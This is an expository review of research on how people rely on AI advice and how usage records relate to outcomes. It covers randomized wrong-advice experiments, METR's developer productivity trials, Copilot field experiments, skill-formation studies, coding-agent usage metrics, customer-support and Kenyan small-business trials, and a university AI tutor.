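Experience seems to protect people somewhat from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

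Even so, these figures don't prove that experienced radiologists judge advice better. Accuracy under wrong advice depends on how often people would have been right alone and how often they keep a right answer. Suppose experienced radiologists would be right 80% of the time without advice and inexperienced ones 40%. If both groups kept half of their right answers when the advice was wrong, they would score 40% and 20%, similar to the actual result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need each group's accuracy without advice.

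In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less likely to follow its wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were also more accurate when it was wrong. They consulted the chatbot less often, but were not clearly less likely to follow it once they had. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong advice.

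The result for trust is hard to interpret because participants rated their trust after the task, which makes trust a post-randomization variable. Someone who caught the chatbot making mistakes had good reason to report less trust. Participants also took the reasoning test after the task, but a few minutes with a chatbot probably affected their scores less.

In the second experiment, trust again predicted following the chatbot's advice, but reasoning ability and need for cognition did not. That analysis appears to combine right and wrong advice, so it could miss people who, like Eva, follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. Confidence may also matter. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who were confident in their initial answer relied more on themselves, especially when that answer was right.

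People can also avoid bad advice by not asking for any. In the third experiment, without incentives or feedback, people who consulted the chatbot at most once got 41.9% of the wrong-advice questions right, compared with 26.8% for those who consulted it more often. Most of the first group never saw the wrong advice, so their higher score doesn't measure how well they would have judged it.

Randomizing errors shows how much harm bad advice does, but it doesn't explain why one person accepts the advice and another rejects it. Someone who accepts it may not have checked it, may have checked but lacked the knowledge to find the mistake, or may have decided the model was probably right. Trusting the model can be sensible when it is usually right and checking takes a long time. Each reason would lower relative self-reliance in the same way, but the remedies differ. Reminders might help people who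 don't check, but people who lack the knowledge need training or a better model.

Researchers could separate these reasons by randomly varying one at a time, for example by giving some people a fact that exposes the error or telling some how often the model is wrong. Other studies record even less about why people defer. The biology novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial described their experiences but not their reasons for each answer. Logs of how closely customer support agents follow suggested replies don't show what the agents would have written themselves.

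### Inferring from mouse and keyboard activity what people took in

People who write with AI can paste a paragraph into a document without reading it, so accepted text is even harder to interpret than an accepted answer. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ordinary mouse and keyboard records can show what people have taken in. Each of their 62 participants used GPT-5.4 to help write one of three notices, such as an advertisement for a roommate. Software then turned statements from the finished texts into 1,187 multiple-choice questions.

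Participants correctly answered 74% of the questions about their own notices. Each question had four options, so someone who didn't know the answer would guess correctly a quarter of the time. After correcting for guessing, participants had taken in about 66% of the statements. They couldn't recognize what the other third said a few minutes after submitting it.

To predict which statements people would recognize, Mei and colleagues traced each statement through the chat and successive drafts, and matched it to nearby pointer movements and to actions such as scrolling, copying and editing. They trained a model, TraceMind, on these records and tested it on participants whose data it had not seen. Given one recognized statement and one missed statement, TraceMind ranked the recognized one higher 81% of the time, compared with 65% for a simpler model that used only the statement's text and context.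 TraceMind was less good at finding the missed statements, with an average precision of 49%, compared with about 26% for picking statements at random.

Participants recognized statements they had copied word for word from the model about as often as those that entered the draft in different words (73.7% and 74.5%). Recognition varied more with later editing: participants recognized 67.7% of the statements they never edited, 76.3% of those they edited once, and 79.4% of those they edited repeatedly. If a trial measures reliance by how much of the model's text survives unchanged, that measure could therefore be a very weak indicator of how carefully people read the text.

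The records also showed some mistakes that participants didn't know they had made. Participants were highly confident in a third of their wrong answers. They had gone back to the statement in their draft in 43% of those cases, compared with 57% of the cases where they were confident and right.

People may remember the statements they edit because editing helps memory, or because they edit statements they already care about. Asking a random half of participants to edit certain statements would show whether editing improves recognition. Someone can also remember false advice perfectly and still believe it, so recognizing a statement is different from judging it. In a laboratory trial, a similar method based on interaction data might show whether a novice read the model's instructions, which a transcript cannot. Researchers would first have to test the method in that setting, because people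 who read while holding a pipette make few mouse movements.

### Making people check or wait

Researchers can test whether checking or waiting improves people's use of advice by assigning it at random. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing interventions, which interrupt people before they adopt the AI's answer, with 199 participants. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and participants with a high need for cognition benefited most.

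Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that have improved reliance. They found no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty. Most of the experiments they reviewed used novices or online workers, who may have had little reason to care about the answer.

An intervention that reduces over-reliance can still leave people worse off. Suppose a delay raises a group's relative self-reliance from 0.25 to 0.50 but lowers its relative AI reliance from 0.75 to 0.55, because people become more skeptical of all advice. The result depends on the model:

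| | Net gain without the delay | Net gain with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 40 disagreements, wrong in 20 | 15 | 12 |
| AI right in 20 disagreements, wrong in 40 | −15 | −9 |

The delay helps people with the worse model and harms people with the better one. If a study reported only over-reliance, the delay would look like a success in both cases.

Explanations carry the opposite risk, because they can make all advice more persuasive. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, and highlighted the words behind the AI's advice for half of the people, chosen at random. Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%. They conclude that the highlights did more than make people rely on the AI in general, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. However, the results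 are also consistent with self-reliance having fallen as much as AI reliance rose.

Participants in that experiment judged 16 reviews in a row, so highlights on early reviews could have taught them what to look for in later ones. If so, their initial answers on later reviews would be post-randomization variables. The measures would then compare the two groups on different sets of reviews, because the groups' initial answers would be wrong on different ones.

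Newer results on wrong advice are no more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations slightly improved reliance overall, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

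Shaw and Nave's second experiment randomly gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Under this limit, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% without AI and by a similar amount, from 51.9% to 38.9%, with the chatbot available. Participants under time pressure followed right advice less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%) and wrong advice about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). This suggests that time pressure makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also counted unanswered questions as wrong, so the lower rate for right advice may partly reflect participants who ran out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer.

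The effect of a delay on people's judgment therefore remains uncertain. A clearer test would randomize both the delay and the correctness of the advice, and would also have some people answer the same questions without AI, some with the delay and some without it. If waiting improves people's own answers, those without AI will be more accurate with the delay. If waiting makes people better judges of advice, relative self-reliance will rise without an equal fall in relative AI reliance.

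## Usage records in trials with programmers

Programming consists of many small, separate tasks, so researchers can randomize each task instead of each person. Almost all the work also happens on a screen, where software can record it. Trials with programmers therefore have some of the most detailed usage data of any field.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on the task. Of the 246 tasks they completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. When AI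 was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Each developer worked under both conditions and so served as their own control. The tasks still differed in difficulty, so the researchers adjusted for the forecasts:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The effect of AI on the time is e^β − 1. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because developers made them before the coin toss. Before adjustment, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder. After adjustment, the slowdown was 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%).

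The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial they believed it had shortened them by 20%, when it had actually lengthened them. Studies that ask participants how much AI helped them could be wrong in the same way.

When Becker and colleagues estimated the effect for each developer separately, AI appeared to slow down three-quarters of them. However, each developer completed only about 15 tasks, and the interval for the whole trial implies that the individual estimates are very noisy. If AI had slowed every developer by 19%, and all had done the same number of tasks, about 29% of them would still have appeared faster with AI. The trial therefore offers little evidence that some developers truly gained, and is a weak basis for asking what the other quarter did differently.

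### Where the time went

The researchers labeled each stretch of about ten seconds in 143 hours of screen recordings with an activity, such as writing code, prompting an AI or waiting for its output. After excluding recordings with problems, such as a large mismatch with the time the developer had reported, they analyzed 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI.

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more. Because the tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, these differences are better evidence than most usage data, but they don't show which change caused the slowdown. For example, reviewing might have saved time overall by catching mistakes early.

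The recordings also show that developers used no AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed.

Cursor's logs for 13 of the developers showed that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much they changed the code they accepted or how long they spent on output they eventually rejected. All the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the changes and doing the work by hand.

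### Which explanations held up

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and sorted them by the evidence.

| Verdict | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Likely to have contributed (5) | Overoptimism about AI; familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; doing more than the task required; the order of tasks; which developers took part; preferring ease to speed; lower-quality first submissions; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for the AI; failure to get the best from the models |
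| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the measure of time; the statistical method; outdated models |

The evidence for the five likely explanations varies in quality. Some of the strongest concerns familiarity, because developers rated their experience with each type of task before random assignment. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on tasks that required little documentation. But the researchers collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small for such comparisons to be reliable. The evidence about project size and unwritten knowledge comes mainly from what developers said. All the projects were large, so the trial could not compare them with small ones.

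Overoptimism would explain why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down, since nobody required them to use it. They may also have used it because it made the work easier. Some said it did, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

Other comparisons relied on answers developers gave after the trial. Those who said AI had led them to do more than a task required had a smaller slowdown. But this was measured after randomization, and developers whose work with AI had gone well might have been more willing to add features. The explanations in the last row of the table are easier to rule out. For instance, the slowdown was 25% when the researchers timed tasks from the recordings and 24% when they used developers' own reports for the same tasks.

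### Experience with the tool

Some readers suspected that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, saw the result as a sign of a steep learning curve. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was faster with AI.

The paper gives this idea little support. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. The estimated speedup of roughly 25% for people with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience came from a single developer. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moved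 the estimate to about zero.

The trial can't rule out a benefit from long practice either, since two people are too few to reveal it. Even a clear speedup among experienced users could be misleading because, as Becker and colleagues point out, people who use AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. AI would then seem to save them more time only because they had become slower on their own.

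Quentin Anthony, the developer with the largest speedup, offers a different explanation in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. He argues that the benefit has little to do with a developer's ability and more to do with avoiding traps, such as prompting repeatedly in the hope that the model will solve the whole problem. This is plausible, and researchers could look for such behavior in the recordings. But his own 38% speedup isn't strong evidence for it. Even if AI had slowed every developer by 19%, the luckiest of the 16 would have appeared to get a speedup that large in about one trial in four.

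### METR's 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

Neither estimate is statistically significant. Still, chance would not easily explain the difference between the returning developers' result and the original 19% slowdown. They may have benefited from better models or more practice, or the ten who came back may have differed from the six who didn't. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

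The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

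Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other six. The ten tasks would take 20 hours without AI and 14 with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer removes those tasks before any are assigned.

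After learning that they couldn't use AI on certain tasks, developers also failed to finish some of them, and one developer finished none. If they abandoned the longest ones, the completed tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR believes its estimates probably understate the time AI saved these developers.

Coding agents, which can edit files and run programs for many minutes without supervision, also made the work hard to time. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If two one-hour tasks overlap completely, recording an hour for each gives a total of two hours for one hour of work, which hides the benefit of doing both at once. Recording only the minutes of attention each task received avoids the double counting, but developers would have to track every switch. If AI isn't allowed on the second task, checking on the agent may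 slow that task down and make working without AI look slower than it is.

METR has proposed several alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none would also make them less likely to withhold tasks, but it would put off even more AI enthusiasts and require a larger sample. METR also plans to use surveys and observational data.

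METR does not appear to have published results from a redesigned trial. VibecodedThis' blog post *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* mentions a later METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. These estimates are of value, not speed, and the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

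### The Copilot field experiments

The largest trials with programmers tested GitHub Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, an older kind of tool that suggested code as the developer typed. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues analyzed experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. At Microsoft and Accenture, a randomly chosen group got access months before the others. The manufacturer invited everyone within a few weeks, in random order.

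Many programmers with access to an AI assistant didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those given access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5% within two weeks. At Accenture, where developers also got training and encouragement from managers, uptake leveled off at just over 60%.

To estimate the effect on people who adopted Copilot, Cui and colleagues divided the effect of access by the difference in uptake between the treatment and control groups. During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, access raised the number of pull requests (completed work submitted for review) by 3.9%. The estimate for adopters was 22%, which implies an average difference in uptake of only about 18 percentage points. The standard error of the adopter estimate was also 22 percentage points, so that estimate was almost useless on its own.

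The researchers made their final estimate more precise by combining the three companies and giving more weight to weeks when uptake differed most between the arms, such as those after the reminders. They estimated that adoption raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points. This estimate relies on the exclusion restriction, which may not hold at Accenture, where encouragement from managers might have motivated developers in other ways. Becker and colleagues also object to counting pull requests, because AI could lead developers to split the same work into smaller pieces.

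Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without relying on random access. They compared the change in output when developers adopted Copilot with the change among developers who had not adopted it. This gave an increase of 8% at Microsoft, where the randomized method gave 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the randomized method gave 18%. The randomized estimates are imprecise, and the two methods measure effects on somewhat different people, so neither gap proves that the simpler comparison was biased. But that comparison gave the lower estimate at Microsoft and the higher one at Accenture, so researchers with only usage data could not have assumed that it always understates the effect or always overstates it.

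### Who gained from Copilot

At Microsoft, the researchers could also compare developers by time at the company, seniority and earlier output. For each pair in the table, the first figure is for the first group named.

| Groups compared | Suggestions accepted | Increase in pull requests from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and longer-serving | 25.4% and 24.3% (P = 0.14) | 39% and 13% (P = 0.21) |
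| Junior and senior | 25.2% and 24.7% (P = 0.51) | 40% and 7% (P = 0.13) |
| Lower and higher earlier output | 25.9% and 24.2% (P = 0.01) | 33% and 24% (P = 0.65) |

Newer and junior developers seem to have gained more, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Acceptance rates don't help explain them. Junior and senior developers accepted almost the same share of suggestions, yet their estimated gains differed most. Acceptance differed clearly only between developers with lower and higher earlier output, whose estimated gains differed least.

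The effects of access alone differed more clearly. Over the first 29 weeks, access raised pull requests by 13% among junior developers and lowered them by 8% among senior ones, a statistically significant difference. Junior developers were somewhat more likely to adopt Copilot, which may explain part of the difference, but lower uptake can only shrink a benefit, not turn it into a loss. The two analyses therefore differ on whether senior developers gained, perhaps because they cover different weeks and weight them differently.

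Seniority is also a less reliable moderator than time at the company. The researchers measured time at the company at the start of the experiment, but their earliest record of seniority was from March 2023, six months later. The AI arm had a higher share of junior developers than the control arm (61% compared with 55%), although Copilot probably didn't affect many promotions in those six months.

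### Speed and learning

METR measured output, as did Cui and colleagues. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) also tested what programmers learned. In this study, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

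The AI arm finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. It scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (P = 0.01), or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors. Developers in the control arm had run into more errors while working, a median of three compared with one in the AI arm, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that these developers learned by fixing them.

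Keeping AI out of the control group took several attempts. In the first pilot study, 35% of control participants used AI, and about 25% did in the second, even after explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that participants followed the rules.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted people in the AI arm into six patterns. The groups total 24 of the 26 people in that arm, and one person's recording was missing.

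| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
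| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the other three averaged about 69%, slightly above the control arm. These averages don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because the highest score in the table comes from two people and all the participants chose their own way of working. Someone who already understood similar libraries could ask better conceptual questions and would also find the quiz easier. The group that kept asking the AI to fix code may have done so because its members were lost.

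Ranking the groups by score also exaggerates the gap. If the researchers had divided 24 people into six groups of four at random, with scores as spread out as in this trial, the top three groups would have beaten the bottom three by about 15 points on average. The actual gap was 37 points, so the patterns probably have some connection with learning. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the analysis does not establish a causal link. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how AI affects skill in elite programming, likewise treats only the average effect of AI as causal and treats the contrast between patterns as descriptive.

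The number of questions participants asked would have been a poor substitute for the patterns of AI use. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code sent 5 to 15 messages each and had the lowest scores. Whether participants pasted or retyped the AI's code also indicated little about learning. The nine who pasted it and the nine who retyped it had similar quiz scores, although those who pasted finished sooner.

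Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, argues that retyping hid a real speedup, because the AI users who didn't retype code were 25% faster. He is right that retyping wastes time. But excluding those who retyped selects AI users by what they did after assignment, while no one is excluded from the control arm. Those who retyped may have been careful or slow workers who might have been slow with any method. Giving a random half of the AI arm a button that inserts the code would show how much time retyping adds.

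Goedecke also notes that GPT-4o was already an old model and that developers now often let agents write the code. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect them to reduce learning even more because using them requires less participation.

### Usage measures when an agent does the work

A chatbot usually gives one answer per prompt, but an agent can take a long series of actions in response to a single prompt. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project in which 2,801 human prompts led to 16,522 agent turns over 283 sessions, or about six turns per prompt. More than 80% of the prompts had 100 words or fewer, perhaps because the agents could already draw on written background about the project. Someone who spends a day writing such background may then need very few prompts, so a prompt count would make them look like a light user even though the agents do most of the work.

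Token counts are a poor measure of how much the developer contributed. An agent uses tokens when it reads files, runs tests and retries failed changes, so a high total may mean that the task was large or that the agent got stuck.

Messages to an agent also serve different purposes. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analyzed 11,579 sessions in code editors with AI assistants. The median session had three messages, and about 8% of all messages gave the assistant information, such as a recent change to the project. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites this research as showing that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine their requests as they go. A developer who sends ten messages may therefore be correcting a poor agent's mistakes or working out what the software should do.

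Counting accepted lines is also less useful with agents, because developers may let an agent change dozens of files before looking at any. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, instead measures what share of the agent's code survives into the user's commits, the saved versions of a project. It also measures how much the agent rewrites its own code, and how much time, money and user effort each committed line takes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which 44% of agent-written code survived.

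With a survival rate of 44%, the discarded 56% may still have been useful. A developer who asks for three versions of a feature and keeps the best might have a rate of about 33% and possibly better software. Another might keep everything because the code is excellent, or because they never checked it. The survival rate also doesn't show what the developer would have written without the agent. The code might have taken them a week, or they might have decided it wasn't worth writing.

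These studies have no control arm, so they can describe how people work with agents but can't measure uplift. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that such records don't show whether people become better able to do the work on their own. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone in the AI arm finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 people in the control arm. A log of completed tasks would have made the AI arm look better, and only the quiz showed that its members had learned less.

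Usage counts become even less reliable when employers reward high usage. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use after employees gamed it.

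## Usage records in workplaces, small businesses and classrooms

In call centers, small shops and university courses, researchers can usually judge AI assistance by existing measures such as customers' problems solved, profits or grades. Usage records are often good too. But people still choose how to use the model, and in a classroom, access can affect even students who never open the model.

### Customer-support agents who follow suggestions

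*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. Access raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

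When an assistant is introduced in stages, researchers can compare agents who already have it with agents who are still waiting for it. Suppose one group gets it in March and goes from 2.0 to 2.5 issues an hour, while the waiting group goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two improvements, or 0.3 issues an hour. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the assistant.

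Agents who followed the assistant's recommendations more closely gained more. Concluding that following them caused the larger gains requires a stronger assumption, because each agent decided which recommendations to follow. Lasting differences in skill cannot explain the link by themselves, since each agent's gain is measured against their own earlier productivity. But agents followed more recommendations over time, and new agents also improve with practice, so practice could explain part of the link. Agents may also follow a suggestion more often when the customer's problem is common and easy to solve.

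Weaker customer service agents may follow more AI suggestions and also have more room to improve. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed 39% of suggestions and the highest-performing fifth 18%. Suppose access to the AI raised productivity by 30% in the lowest fifth and not at all in the highest, regardless of how many suggestions each agent followed. Agents who followed more suggestions would still have larger gains on average, because more of these agents would come from the lowest fifth. Comparing agents who started at the same level would remove this source of bias.

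Brynjolfsson and colleagues got further evidence from software outages, when the assistant unexpectedly stopped working. Agents remained more productive during outages than they had been before they got the assistant, especially those who had used it for longer and followed it more closely, so they seem to have learned from it. Easy problems are also a less likely explanation here, because agents could not follow suggestions during an outage and did not choose when outages happened. However, they had chosen how closely to follow the assistant beforehand, and conscientious agents might have both read the suggestions more carefully and learned faster from their own mistakes.

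A company could test whether following suggestions causes the gains by encouraging a random half of its agents to follow them more often. Hiding the suggestions in randomly chosen conversations would show how much they help each agent, but not whether an agent who ignores most of them would benefit from following more.

An adherence rate also includes suggestions that match what the agent was about to type anyway, so an experienced agent with a high rate may have learned nothing from the assistant.

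### Business owners who got similar advice

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial in 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. They gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could reply with a number to read more about one of them. The control group got links to business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

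The researchers combined owners' reported revenue and profits into one performance index. Access raised it by 0.05 standard deviations on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The effect differed with how well the business had performed before the trial, which the researchers had planned to test. Access lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations (about 8%) among owners whose businesses had been below the median, and raised it by 0.19 (about 15%) among the others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal version, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a gain of over 15%.

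The loss and the difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several results (P = 0.02 for each). The gain was not quite significant (P = 0.09). Past performance is a sound moderator because the researchers measured it in three surveys before anyone had the assistant. It may still be a proxy for something else, such as having enough money to try new ideas.

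The message counts don't explain the difference. The journal version's appendix, also by Otis and colleagues, gives these figures for owners in the AI arm:

| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question | 90% | 86% |
| Messages sent, average | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Messages sent, median | 9 | 8 |
| Most messages from one owner | 402 | 105 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
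| Suggestions received, median | 15 | 15 |

The low performers sent slightly more messages on average, but one owner sent about 15% of that group's total, and the medians were almost equal. A researcher with only these counts would have had no reason to expect access to help one group and harm the other.

The message counts also include messages that are not business questions. Two people read all 4,810 messages and removed bare numbers such as "3," fragments such as "tell me more," and questions that were not about business. This left 1,450 exchanges, or about 30%. An owner who sends twenty messages may have asked only six business questions.

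The content of the questions did not separate the groups either. Both asked about similar topics, such as new business ideas, farming and finding customers. In the 2024 paper, the researchers trained a model to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner was a high or low performer. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger group. A model that used the assistant's answers did no better. These tests could have missed modest differences, because the interval for the accuracy of the model that used questions runs from 42% to 58%.

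Researchers can read the logs carefully and still reach different conclusions. In a February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to low performers asking for help with harder problems. They later rejected this explanation and concluded that the groups differed in which advice they put into practice.

### What the owners did with the advice

This conclusion rests on surveys in which owners in both arms described recent changes to their businesses. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts, special offers or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Among high performers, access seems to have lowered the share slightly. High performers with access used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones," which the researchers took as a sign of changes tailored to the business.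 One of these owners had started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café on the assistant's advice.

These comparisons are stronger than most analyses of usage data because owners in the control group could also offer discounts. The researchers could compare everyone assigned to each arm, and so estimate how access changed discounting.

However, they chose their search words after reading examples of the descriptions, then tested those words on the same descriptions. This makes chance patterns look more convincing than they are. The search was also crude because it counted any description containing "offer" or "free," so an owner who wrote about offering a new service would count as having mentioned a discount. Testing the same search words on a new sample would be fairer.

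The trial also did not randomize discounts, so it cannot show that they caused the losses. They would have to be extremely harmful to explain the low performers' whole 8% loss. If access led an extra 12% of this group to cut prices or advertise, those owners would have had to lose about two-thirds of their income (8 ÷ 0.12). Something else must account for much of the loss, unless many owners changed their prices without mentioning it or owners who would have given discounts anyway gave larger ones.

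Otis and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the assistant's advice changed what owners did. They checked whether words in the advice later appeared in an owner's description of business changes. Some words would appear in both even if the advice had no effect, since a poultry farmer will get advice about chickens and make changes involving chickens. The assistant received only what the owner typed, so if two owners sent identical messages and got different answers, the difference came from the model's randomness. The researchers therefore adjusted for the words in the owner's questions. After this adjustment, a word in the advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's description, compared with a base rate of about 0.2%.

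This method can provide causal evidence from a chat log, but only if the adjustment captures the whole question. The researchers adjusted for whether the owner had used the same word as the assistant. If a farmer asks about "chicks" and the assistant recommends "vaccination," the farmer may have been planning to vaccinate them already, and the adjustment would miss this. The researchers acknowledge that treating words separately is unrealistic and prefer a method that compares overall meaning. Using that method, they also found that advice influenced changes. A future trial could make the method more reliable by generating several answers to each question and sending one at random.

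The Kenyan result seems to contradict the customer-support study, where weaker workers gained most. Otis and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A support agent gets a suggestion for one customer's problem, and most suggestions are probably useful. A shop owner has to choose among a dozen or more ideas, some of which would harm the business, and weaker owners may be worse at choosing. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in country, model, type of work and many other ways.

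### An AI tutor for whole classes

Liu and colleagues randomized instructors instead of students in the University of Maryland trial, which found lower grades and less online participation with access to an AI tutor. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 of the 30 instructors added the tutor to their courses in the fall of 2025. The tutor was based on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. Instructors also decided whether it answered directly or guided students as a human tutor would.

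About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Students seem to have used the tutor mainly to get answers, but a student who asks for an explanation may be avoiding work or trying hard to understand. The researchers acknowledge that these categories are not direct evidence that students let the tutor think for them.

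Students with higher high school grades were generally less likely to use the tutor than students with the lowest grades, so comparing users with non-users in the same class would make the tutor look worse than it is. In surveys, users were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The tutor may have replaced those questions, or students who were reluctant to approach an instructor may have preferred the tutor from the start.

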